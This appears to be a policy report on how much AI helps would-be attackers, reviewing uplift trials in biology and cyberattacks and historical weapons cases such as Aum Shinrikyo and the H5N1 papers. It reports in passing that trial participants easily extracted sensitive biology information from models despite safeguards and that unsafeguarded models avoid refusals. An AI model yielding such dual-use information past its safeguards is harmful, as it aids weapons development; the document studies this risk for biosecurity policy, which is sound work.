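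Insiders already have information about their target. Vitek Boden had worked for the contractor that installed the sewage control system in Maroochy Shire, Australia. The council turned him down for a job, and in 2000 he used what he knew to release about 800,000 litres of raw sewage. Outsiders can pay insiders for it. In 2025 criminals bribed support staff at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase to copy customers' details, then demanded $20 million from the company.

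Boden already had the technical skill that most resentful employees lack and that AI could supply. AI could help many people this way, because ordinary staff at any plant know things that Volt Typhoon spent months inside Littleton's network to learn.

AI also helps intruders use the secrets they find during an attack. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) lists the use of newly discovered credentials among the signs of an AI-run attack. An intruder who buys one password can then use it to find others that are not for sale.

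### One leak, two global attacks

The best-known secret attack tool to leak is EternalBlue, an exploit for a Windows flaw that the NSA reportedly used for more than five years. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April.

Within 28 days of the leak, somebody had built EternalBlue, the agency's once-secret exploit, into WannaCry. This malware spread from computer to computer and demanded a ransom. It infected more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries and disrupted many British hospitals. NotPetya, which also used EternalBlue, followed in June, within eleven weeks of the leak. It disabled companies around the world, and the White House put the damage at about $10 billion. The US and British governments blame North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya.

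Microsoft had published a patch before the leak, though, so the flaw was already an N-day. The Shadow Brokers' leak added the finished exploit, which few people in 2017 could have built from the patch alone. AI now does more of that work, so the same leak would probably add less today. But a leak before any patch would add more than it used to, because far more people could now turn the exploit into an attack like WannaCry.

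How long a leak stays dangerous depends on the secret. An owner can change a password in minutes, but owners took months or years to install the Windows patch. Plant drawings stay accurate until somebody rebuilds the plant, so the documents Volt Typhoon took may be useful for a long time, but only against the places they describe.

### What case reports leave out

Reports of attacks are a biased sample because they leave out people who gave up before trying. Suppose a hundred people want to damage a plant, ninety give up because they can't find out how it works, and eight of the other ten get in. Investigators see at most ten attempts, eight of them successful, so they may underestimate how often a lack of information about the plant stops people.

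A few such failures do become known. Dragos says its analysts regularly find programs that were written to attack industrial systems but, like ZionSiphon, don't work. A broken program rarely shows, however, whether its author lacked private knowledge, skill or patience.

Successful intrusions can also go unrecorded. WaterISAC's *Dragos Releases 2026 OT Cybersecurity Year in Review Report* relays an estimate that only 30 percent of industrial networks have the monitoring to see what happens on them. In most cases, operators notice an intruder only after equipment behaves oddly. Dragos believes some groups are quietly mapping plants' controls, and these groups would be missing from the record until they act. Dragos sells this monitoring, so it has a reason to stress the gap, but Volt Typhoon's five-year intrusions suggest the gap is real.

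These two gaps bias the record in opposite directions. The missing failures make target-specific information look less important than it is, while the missing intrusions hide how many people have already obtained it. Researchers could avoid the first problem by running an experiment like Frenos's and giving some models full information about a plant, others only what an outsider could find, and others details that are partly wrong. Comparing how often each group succeeds would show how much the private information contributes.

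## Trials that measure how much AI helps people

Uplift trials could separate the effects of skill and private knowledge better than case reports can, because researchers decide which participants get AI and what else they can use. So far, researchers have used these trials to study only skill. In the published trials, AI helped novices a lot with biology questions they could answer on a computer. It helped much less with laboratory work or a complete cyberattack, but newer models have since surpassed the ones used in those trials.

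### Active Site's laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a physical laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI's effect on biology, ran it in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus.

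Half the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other half had only the internet. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI but none in laboratory methods. They had to work out the methods themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

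The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. With AI, 4 of 77 people did (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of 76 without it (6.6 percent). Chance could easily produce a difference of one person.

Most forecasters expected a very different result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts were 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without.

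AI did seem to help with parts of the work. At 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI reached the step. When the task was to keep cells alive and growing, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. They added this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished.

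Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is fair only if "large" means much more than a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

### Bad advice as well as missing skill

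People disagreed about why AI had helped so little. Some thought the trial confirmed that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which a chatbot can't pass on. Others thought the models weren't good enough yet. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked for an answer in the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Their analysis was a joint project of RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

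In one task, people had to choose the right materials, which they could do entirely on a computer, before assembling anything by hand. The trial recorded 56 of 60 AI users as choosing correctly, but many of the 56 had requested several items, only some of them right. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 percent) finished the task. The original count of 56 therefore made clumsy laboratory work look like a bigger obstacle than it was.

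If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the hands-on work. Still, a lack of hands-on skill can't be the whole explanation. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, and they think a new trial could show more uplift. I think that's likely, although correct advice on one step doesn't guarantee that a novice will get through the next.

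The participants also struggled to get good help from the models. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a photo of their work, and people who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique after watching someone do it. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to think AI helped them less, while the other group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

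The internet-only group's success at growing cells was also a surprise. The researchers had expected the task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of these novices managed it without a mentor or AI. At least some tacit laboratory skill was therefore easier to acquire than experts had assumed.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier, much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to carry out a common, harmless procedure with bacteria over three days. Three of the five who had ChatGPT o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still appear by chance about a quarter of the time.

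The paper gives totals after a second attempt of four out of five successes with AI and three out of five without. The second total conflicts with the paper's report of only one further success in the internet group, which would make two. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so the pilot can't show what novices would achieve with AI alone. The researchers did see AI give bad advice when an earlier version of ChatGPT they tried kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none.

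### Why computer tasks gave a different answer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect on tasks that people do entirely on a computer. They gave 57 novices questions from eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

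On three of the four problem sets that experts had also attempted, novices with AI scored higher than experts without it. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices' own skill probably hardly mattered, and many of them would probably have done best by copying the model's answer.

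Novices using AI still got about five out of six answers wrong, according to figures in *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post critical of the study. It puts their accuracy at 5 percent without AI and 17 percent with it. The ratio of 4.16 doesn't show how low both figures are. Dividing these rounded figures gives 3.4, so the 4.16 presumably comes from a statistical model.

This study found much more uplift than Active Site did, but better models can't explain the difference because both used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. The two results are easier to reconcile if the models gave useful but unreliable advice. Going from 5 to 17 percent is a large improvement on a test, but someone who follows one wrong answer early in laboratory work may waste days and produce nothing. The computer-based part of the Active Site task went wrong this way. Novices can also fail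 for lack of manual skill, but even one with perfect technique would have needed better advice.

So the premise that AI makes general skill easy to get was already partly true for computer-based biology in 2025, because a novice could get answers without learning the subject. It was not yet true for laboratory work, where a lack of ordinary skill would have stopped most novices before a lack of private knowledge did. The claim that private knowledge is the bottleneck therefore did not yet apply to novices in the laboratory.

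### Benchmark scores and laboratory performance

Many people had expected AI to help more in the laboratory trial because models had scored well on tests. In a reflection published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's authors recalls that o3 had scored higher than 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Active Site's participants had access to o3 for the whole eight weeks, and it didn't measurably help them finish.

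Part of the reason may be that experts write the test questions. An expert describes a problem in technical terms and leaves out what doesn't matter, while a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. As METR points out, a trial measures the model and its user together, so it can underestimate what more practised users would achieve.

Models still have trouble with *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), one of the newer tests that resemble laboratory work more closely. AI agents were given 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories and asked to choose the next step. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the marking criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge.

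This bears on private knowledge because the agents were given records that were unlikely to be on the open internet, but used them poorly. However, Reilly and colleagues work for the company that made the test, and the test's criteria reflect what each laboratory decided, even though a different choice might sometimes have been just as good.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduces 100 routine tasks, also suggests that earlier tests miss the failed experiments and ambiguous results of everyday laboratory work. Those tests take their images and charts from scientific papers.

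Laboratory robots may eventually make the user's manual skill less important. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading models match or exceed human experts on tasks that combine biology with programming. In one check, an older OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot carried out successfully. The user would still need access to such a robot and to the materials.

### A trial on cyberattacks

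If bench skill is the main obstacle in biology, AI should help most with cyberattacks, because an attacker does everything on a computer. The one large trial, which the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND, found only modest signs of this (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of varying skill attempted security exercises, half with AI tools and half without.

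On three complete attacks, the differences between the groups were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with a technical background. Novices who finished an exercise did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but this difference wasn't significant either.

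AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give people the basic skills or the motivation to keep going. That could increase the number of attackers without making any of them very skilled. Refusals held people back. The model refused at least one request from half of the participants with AI, and 40 percent of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. Attackers who use downloadable models without safeguards wouldn't face these refusals.

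These results are a poor guide to how much AI will help people at the end of 2026. The trial's newest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from August 2025, eight months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If a model can carry out most of an attack alone, the user's skill matters less than it did for someone consulting a chatbot in 2025.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study outside the security field, gives a rough idea of how much difference a newer model can make. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models, some using Claude Opus 4.6 and others the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

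### Newer models and more expert users

Most biology trials of 2026 models come from the developers, which report them in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. In April 2026, Anthropic described a trial in which biologists with PhDs wrote a plan for a difficult virology procedure. Twelve used Mythos Preview, ten used the older Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet. Graders checked the plans for 18 critical errors, any of which would make the procedure fail.

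Plans that biologists wrote with Mythos Preview had 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6, and were significantly better than plans written with only the internet. Nobody produced a complete plan, and the best still had two critical errors. Working alone, the model averaged 4.0 critical errors over five attempts, so the biologists don't seem to have added much. Even someone with a perfect plan would still have to do the lab work, which Anthropic stresses is hard for experts too.

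Anthropic ran a similar comparison in chemistry for Mythos 5, released in June. Seven chemists with PhDs used the model and three had only the internet. The model helped significantly, and participants mostly rated the help as moderate. The resulting plans looked plausible, but nobody tested them, and they had gaps that the model couldn't close. The size of the effect is very uncertain because the comparison group had only three people.

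A defensive exercise provides more evidence about expertise that few people have. Anthropic asked six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Three were plant disease specialists, two of them world-leading, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams produced better plans than any specialist team. Anthropic suggests that access to the model "nullified" the advantage of specialist knowledge.

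Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 in September with two specialist and three generalist teams. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists'. The specialists still noticed that one approach had a drawback the model had missed. Anthropic also found that users who know how to challenge the model catch more of its errors, which is consistent with the difficulties Active Site's novices had.

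These exercises come closest to testing whether AI can replace scarce specialist know-how. Chan and colleagues likewise expect that experts may use AI to cross into neighbouring fields. But eleven teams are too few to settle much, and all of them had AI, so the exercises can't show how far behind the generalists would have been without it. The teams also produced only plans, and specialists might regain their advantage when a plan had to work in a laboratory.

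*Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from Reflection, another AI developer, describes a small trial that made a different comparison. Novices had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus, some using an early version of Reflection's Beam model and others using Kimi K3, a Chinese model. This design measures how much more a new model helps than an existing one, which is useful for deciding whether to release it. But it would show little difference if both models helped a great deal.

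No published bench trial seems to have used 2026 models or tested experts with any model. This is a serious gap because Rodriguez and colleagues' findings suggest that the mid-2025 result is out of date. Such trials are slow to organise. METR reports that Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that four new leading models came out while it was running. Reflection says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

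### What the trials held fixed

A trial can measure only the effect of what differs between its groups. Active Site gave both groups an equipped laboratory, the necessary materials and a harmless task with a known solution. Hong and colleagues list the first two among the trial's limits, because participants never had to set up a laboratory or obtain materials. The known solution matters just as much for this report's question, because it meant that participants didn't need any private knowledge.

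In terms of the earlier example, the trial in effect set private knowledge, *k*, to 1 for everyone. Both min(*s*, *k*) and *s* × *k* then equal skill, *s*, so the trial's results would fit both models equally well. Even a very large uplift would not have been evidence for or against the claim about private knowledge.

The other trials have the same limitation.

| Trial | What everyone had | What differed |
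|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory, materials, task with a known solution | Access to AI |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Laboratory, materials, help from experts when stuck | Access to AI |
| Zhang and colleagues | The same questions and the internet | Access to AI |
| Aguirre and colleagues | The same security exercises | Access to AI |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | A task with a published solution | Access to AI, and which model |
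| *Beam Model Technical Report* | The same planning task | Which model |

In one task, Zhang and colleagues gave the novices the published paper that the problem was based on. They think this probably made the measured uplift smaller, since people without AI no longer had to find the paper. If so, even public information can change how much uplift a trial measures. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare people who had the paper with people who lacked it.

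The RAND trial came a little closer, because some exercises required people to discover a software flaw. There, AI could have supplied a missing fact as well as the skill to use it. But a flaw in an exercise may be much easier to find than one that people have missed during years of searching a widely used program. The trial also had no group that was told about the flaw in advance, so it didn't show how much of the difficulty lay in finding it.

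A few tests of AI models without human users do involve unpublished data. In one Anthropic test, models receive measurements of how well some RNA sequences perform an undisclosed function, then predict the results for other sequences. Mythos 5.1 scored above the 90th percentile of 57 skilled people who had tried the same task. In a second version, the models also received eight earlier attempts with their scores, and their time limit rose from two hours to 24, so any improvement could come from either change or both.

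OpenAI has tested whether a model can predict unpublished experimental results. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of the test, which used 21 results from seven academics. The model reads about each experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates how likely the result is to support the hypothesis. A model that did this reliably would make some unpublished results less valuable as secrets. But 21 results is a small sample, and predicting whether an experiment supports a hypothesis is much easier than predicting the detailed measurements someone would need to design something new.

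## Weapons history: secrecy, know-how and published research

The trials supplied participants with materials and a task that somebody had already solved. People who tried to build weapons in the past had to find everything themselves, so their records are better evidence of which inputs were scarce. In the best-known cases, bad management and a lack of materials or practical know-how usually hindered them more than a lack of secret information did. Research on viruses may be the exception, where the missing input could be a single fact that nobody has yet published.

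### Designing a bomb from public sources

In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, began testing whether a country with modest resources could design a bomb without secret information. Officials worried about the "Nth country", meaning whichever country got the bomb next. The laboratory assigned two physicists who had just finished their PhDs, and a third joined them in 1965. They had computer support but could read only unclassified work.

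The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, reports that the laboratory let the physicists communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression. They finished their report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. A State Department official called the design "workable". James Frank, a senior weapons designer at Livermore, told the physicists that the explosion would have been of the same order as the one at Hiroshima.

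In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) doubts that the experiment shows as much as people think. He points out that censors removed the passages that would show whether the design worked. In the remaining text, two reviewers write that the laboratory's calculations disagreed with some of the physicists' figures and that the physicists were too confident. The three physicists had tested nothing, while American and Soviet designers trusted their weapons because they had tested so many.

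Documents released since then add only a little evidence that the experiment succeeded. They show Frank telling officials that it was a success, but Frank also edited the report and made the comparison with Hiroshima. The State Department official had attended a briefing on the project. All the public evidence of success therefore originated at Livermore, much of it with Frank.

If the design was roughly right, secrecy had protected it less than its owners hoped. Skilled people had worked out private knowledge from public sources, as Bostrom's "suitably prepared developer" would. They also knew that a bomb was possible, which gave them a great advantage over the wartime designers, who weren't sure. That had been public knowledge since 1945, so later secrecy couldn't hide it.

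Frank put the three physicists in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and he didn't think just any three could have produced the design. AI that makes such skill common would presumably let more people attempt a design, but designing the weapon cost less than producing the nuclear material would have. The physicists' imaginary country would have had to spend about $60 million, at 1960s prices, on plants to produce the material. Running the plants would have cost another $10 million a year and required several hundred employees.

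The National Security Archive is appealing against some of the censorship. It agrees that design information deserves special protection, but considers access to nuclear material the biggest barrier. Wellerstein likewise stresses that designing a bomb on paper is trivial compared with making one. So private knowledge was probably not the main obstacle to building nuclear weapons even in the 1960s, and an AI system that shortened the design work would not relieve the shortage of material.

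### Aum Shinrikyo's failure

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on weapons. Its leaders included a doctor and a scientist who had done doctoral work in virology. Between 1990 and 1993 it repeatedly tried to spread two biological agents in and around Tokyo. As far as anyone knows, these attempts harmed nobody. Its chemical attacks in 1994 and 1995 killed 20 people and made thousands ill, but fell far short of the apocalypse its leader, Shoko Asahara, wanted to bring about.

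The fullest account comes from a team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. According to CNAS (2011), the think tank that published it, the team interviewed and wrote to former leaders of the cult Aum Shinrikyo. Bleek, who helped with the early stages of this work, draws on it in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never obtained a harmful form of either agent, and that if it had, it would probably have failed at one of several later stages. Aum was short of several inputs, so supplying any one of them might not have changed the outcome.

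Hardly any of what the Aum Shinrikyo cult lacked was secret. Presenting a study of the cult in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig explains that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. The cult's chief biologist had worked on viruses and knew little about bacteria. Plenty of ordinary bacteriologists had the necessary feel, so it was a general skill rather than private knowledge.

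AI is supposed to supply general skill. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) suggests that Aum's chief biologist might have succeeded with an AI laboratory assistant that gave tailored instructions and helped with troubleshooting. Bleek's account makes that doubtful, because better laboratory advice would have solved only some of the cult's problems.

Many of the others involved people. Leaders exaggerated the progress of their pet projects to please Asahara. The cult had a short attention span and rushed past technical problems. It avoided legitimate suppliers, presumably because it feared investigators would trace its orders. Danzig's team found the Japanese police "remarkably lax", yet their occasional interest led the cult to shelve its weapons programmes several times.

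Analysts disagree about how reassuring this is. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) argues that biological weapons must be much harder for terrorists to make than many people had claimed, since a rich, motivated group with dedicated staff failed. Bleek agrees that they are harder to make than popular accounts suggest, but attributes the failure about equally to this difficulty and to the cult's incompetence, and expects that a later group could be more competent. Asahara concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

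### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Aum is a standard example in the argument over whether tacit knowledge still protects anyone. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that AI developers' safety assessments rely too much on that protection. Their best evidence is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist who built a bomb in 2011 with no scientific training. He learned what he needed from the internet, and when written instructions were not enough, he kept trying until he solved the problems. According to the blog post *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), Brent and McKelvey consider his chemistry easily more complex than the laboratory work of handling animal viruses.

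Brent and McKelvey then break technical success down into elements that someone could describe in words. They asked three AI models from 2024 for help with a test case, recreating a live virus, and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that such models can already guide a motivated user. In the first version of the paper, from June 2025, they warned that it might already be too late for better tests of AI models to help. In the summary of the final version, from December, they write more mildly that better tests might reduce the risk, but broader measures may still be needed.

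Their argument depends heavily on their definition of tacit knowledge, which covers only what people can't easily express. Anything a model manages to explain therefore stops counting as tacit. But an accurate explanation of every step doesn't show that a novice could carry the steps out, and nobody in their study tried. Breivik is also an awkward example for biology if Danzig is right that chemistry is closer to following a recipe. His case may show only that an untrained person can master the easier of the two.

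Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2026) makes the best-developed case that scarce know-how does limit harm, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article in a Georgetown University journal. She studies the history of biological weapons programmes, and her strongest example is Soviet. A Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan, but the staff there couldn't produce it until a team of the original designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the factory then took three more years, and the whole transfer took five. The final weapon differed from the institute's design.

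She objects to definitions that reduce tacit knowledge to tips somebody could write down. Some know-how is unconscious, so an expert can't pass it on even when asked. Some belongs to a team, and disappears when the team splits up. A novice also can't tell when an AI system's advice is wrong and, even with correct advice, lacks the skill to carry it out or adapt it to a different laboratory.

Her other main argument is that the stages of making a weapon are hard to integrate. Turning a biological agent into a weapon takes further stages, each of which needs different skills and can ruin the work of the stage before. Most studies of AI look only at the beginning of this process. Secret programmes find the later stages especially hard because they usually start with little expertise, and secrecy makes it harder for their staff to learn from one another.

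*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an October 2026 article by Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues at SecureBio, is the most direct reply. They separate basic laboratory skills, which people learn in weeks or months, from expert judgement, which takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills and that these are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and each year 7,500 students, some still at school, enter an international competition to engineer organisms.

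Those numbers show that many people learn with teachers and proper equipment, not how quickly someone could learn alone. Active Site's trial is better evidence of that, but the wrong advice that Rodriguez and colleagues found means we can't tell from the trial how much of the novices' difficulty came from a lack of tacit knowledge.

In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera makes the sceptical case for general readers by comparing laboratory biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn as apprentices. A reader who has worked with DNA replied that the essay exaggerates how much technique most of the work requires. Even the most sceptical experts Olvera interviewed expected that AI-guided laboratory robots could eventually make this expertise easy to transfer.

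The two camps are partly discussing different goals. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence comes mostly from governments that wanted weapons they could produce in bulk and rely on in a war. Jia and colleagues ask whether a person without experience could produce a pathogen in a laboratory. Building a reliable weapon in bulk could be very hard even if producing a pathogen in a laboratory is fairly easy.

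*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also define "communal" tacit knowledge differently. The paper describes it as something that emerges when people combine several fields. AI might well supply that, because a model's training text covers all of them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses the term for what one particular team has worked out together and no member fully possesses. A model can't have learned that from its training text if nobody wrote it down.

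Only this second kind is private knowledge. The Soviet factory is some of the best historical support for the claim that private knowledge limits harm. It had instructions, samples, staff and government backing, but it still needed the few people who had made the weapon before. Adaptation took another three years after the visit and required experiments at the site, which AI might speed up without access to any secrets.

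Poor management is a rival explanation for much of this history. *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (Adalja, 2015) lists the five programmes that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book on the subject draws on: the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes, and that of Aum. In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a discussion of the book by several scholars, Eden attributes the weakness of the American programme to poor coordination and low priority. The Soviet programme suffered from rigid planning and faked results, but over decades it got past the barriers and produced enormous quantities of biological agents.

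Eden also describes research on the nuclear programmes of Iraq and Libya, where frightened scientists gave their dictators unrealistic timetables and both programmes failed. Aum's leaders flattered Asahara in much the same way. AI can give a group better technical advice, but it can't easily make people tell a violent leader that the project is going badly.

### The bird flu papers

The dispute over tacit knowledge is about whether published information is enough to do harm. In 2011 the US government had to decide whether information in two papers submitted to Science and Nature was too dangerous to publish. The papers described how Ron Fouchier, in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, in Wisconsin, had separately altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a substitute for people.

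The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the papers without the details that would let someone repeat the work. Nature's editor called this advice unprecedented. A member of Fouchier's team said the group had "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that both journals accepted the idea in principle, on condition that the government created a system for sharing the missing details with scientists who needed them.

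No such system existed by the following spring. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization advised publishing both papers in full. The board met again in March to consider revised versions, new data and a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

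The majority had three main reasons for openness. They didn't think the revised papers would enable anyone to do harm soon. Knowing which changes mattered might help health officials watch for dangerous viruses in animals and prepare vaccines. And if the United States held back useful health information, other countries might stop sharing theirs. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka thought the board had come to understand the public health value better.

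The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could be directly misused. They also doubted its benefits, because viruses in nature might evolve differently from those in the laboratory, and looking for the published changes could then distract health officials from more important ones. They also thought existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly contagious flu before it spread.

The most basic disagreement was over whether any of the altered viruses was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. The majority believed that none of them was, and the minority believed that Fouchier's appeared to be. Eighteen board members with access to the authors and secret briefings couldn't agree on whether one paper was dangerous, so it will be hard to decide reliably which information should stay private. Even the majority said that the paper should leave out anything that would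 enable someone to make a virus with both properties.

Both sides wanted a way to give sensitive results only to people with a legitimate need, an idea that current proposals for tiered access to new biological data also use. Without such a system, the board could only choose between releasing the details to everyone and withholding them even from people who might use them well. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) uses the case to argue that existing security practices in biology suit dangerous materials better than dangerous information. It recommends assessing the hazard before anyone does the research, because the knowledge already exists by the time a paper reaches a journal.

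The 2023 editorial *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern* concludes that the controversy "was never resolved". By then, COVID-19 had revived it.

### Esvelt's argument about naming dangerous viruses

In 2021 the US aid agency USAID announced DEEP VZN, a programme to find unknown viruses that might cause pandemics and publish their genomes. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT who favours keeping such findings secret, argued that the programme would make a pandemic more likely.

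He estimated that tens of thousands of people already had the skill to make a virus from its genome. If so, a lack of skill no longer protects the world from them, but they still don't know which virus would cause a pandemic. A public list of viruses judged capable of causing one would give them all that knowledge at once, and nobody could withdraw it afterwards.

This closely fits the claim that private knowledge is the bottleneck. Nobody has the knowledge, even in secret, until researchers do the work. It also leads to the multiplying model's prediction that the more people AI equips with laboratory skill, the more harm each such discovery could do once it is public.

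Esvelt may overestimate how many people could act on the list, since Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history suggests that skill with one procedure may not carry over to another laboratory or to the rest of a project. Even a few hundred capable people would still be too many if one of them wanted to cause a pandemic, and AI could increase that number.

Virologists object more strongly to restrictions on research. Felicia Goodrum, an editor of the Journal of Virology, argued in a defence of virology reported by Medical Xpress (2023) that scientists must be able to use modern biological tools on viruses to respond quickly to new ones. The interviewer in *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership* had heard Esvelt say that nobody should do experiments on viruses likely to cause pandemics. The interviewer was very sceptical that anyone could know what they were doing with a new virus,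 even one from a familiar family, without testing it in animals.

Fauci, the former head of the US infectious disease institute, described an approach that might avoid part of this conflict. Researchers would develop a vaccine against a typical member of each virus family, in the hope that it would also work against related viruses. That might require less research into which virus is most dangerous. The interviewer doubted that this would always work, since a new virus could differ from its family in some important way.

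The list's usefulness also depends on its accuracy. The dissenters' point about bird flu, that laboratory results may not match what happens in nature, applies here too. If researchers often pick the wrong viruses, the list is less useful to both attackers and people preparing vaccines. If they pick correctly, the balance depends on what defenders can do with the list. A software maker can send out a patch within weeks, whereas a vaccine has to be developed, tested, manufactured and given to millions of people. Esvelt's argument therefore seems strongest against publishing results that defenders can't act on soon, and weaker against research whose results go first to vaccine makers.

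### How much a few famous cases can show

Money and scientific degrees are not always enough to succeed (Aum), and formal training is not always necessary (Breivik). A single case can disprove a universal claim, but it can't show how often such people succeed.

Rosenau's inference from Aum's failure is weak because it rests on a single case. If groups like Aum had an even chance of success, a single attempt would still fail half the time. By the usual statistical standard, one failure rules out only success rates above 95 percent. Bleek knows of just two non-state attempts at this kind of biological attack, Aum's and the anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001. Danzig compared the situation to Russian roulette, where a player cannot tell from many harmless chambers whether the next one is loaded.

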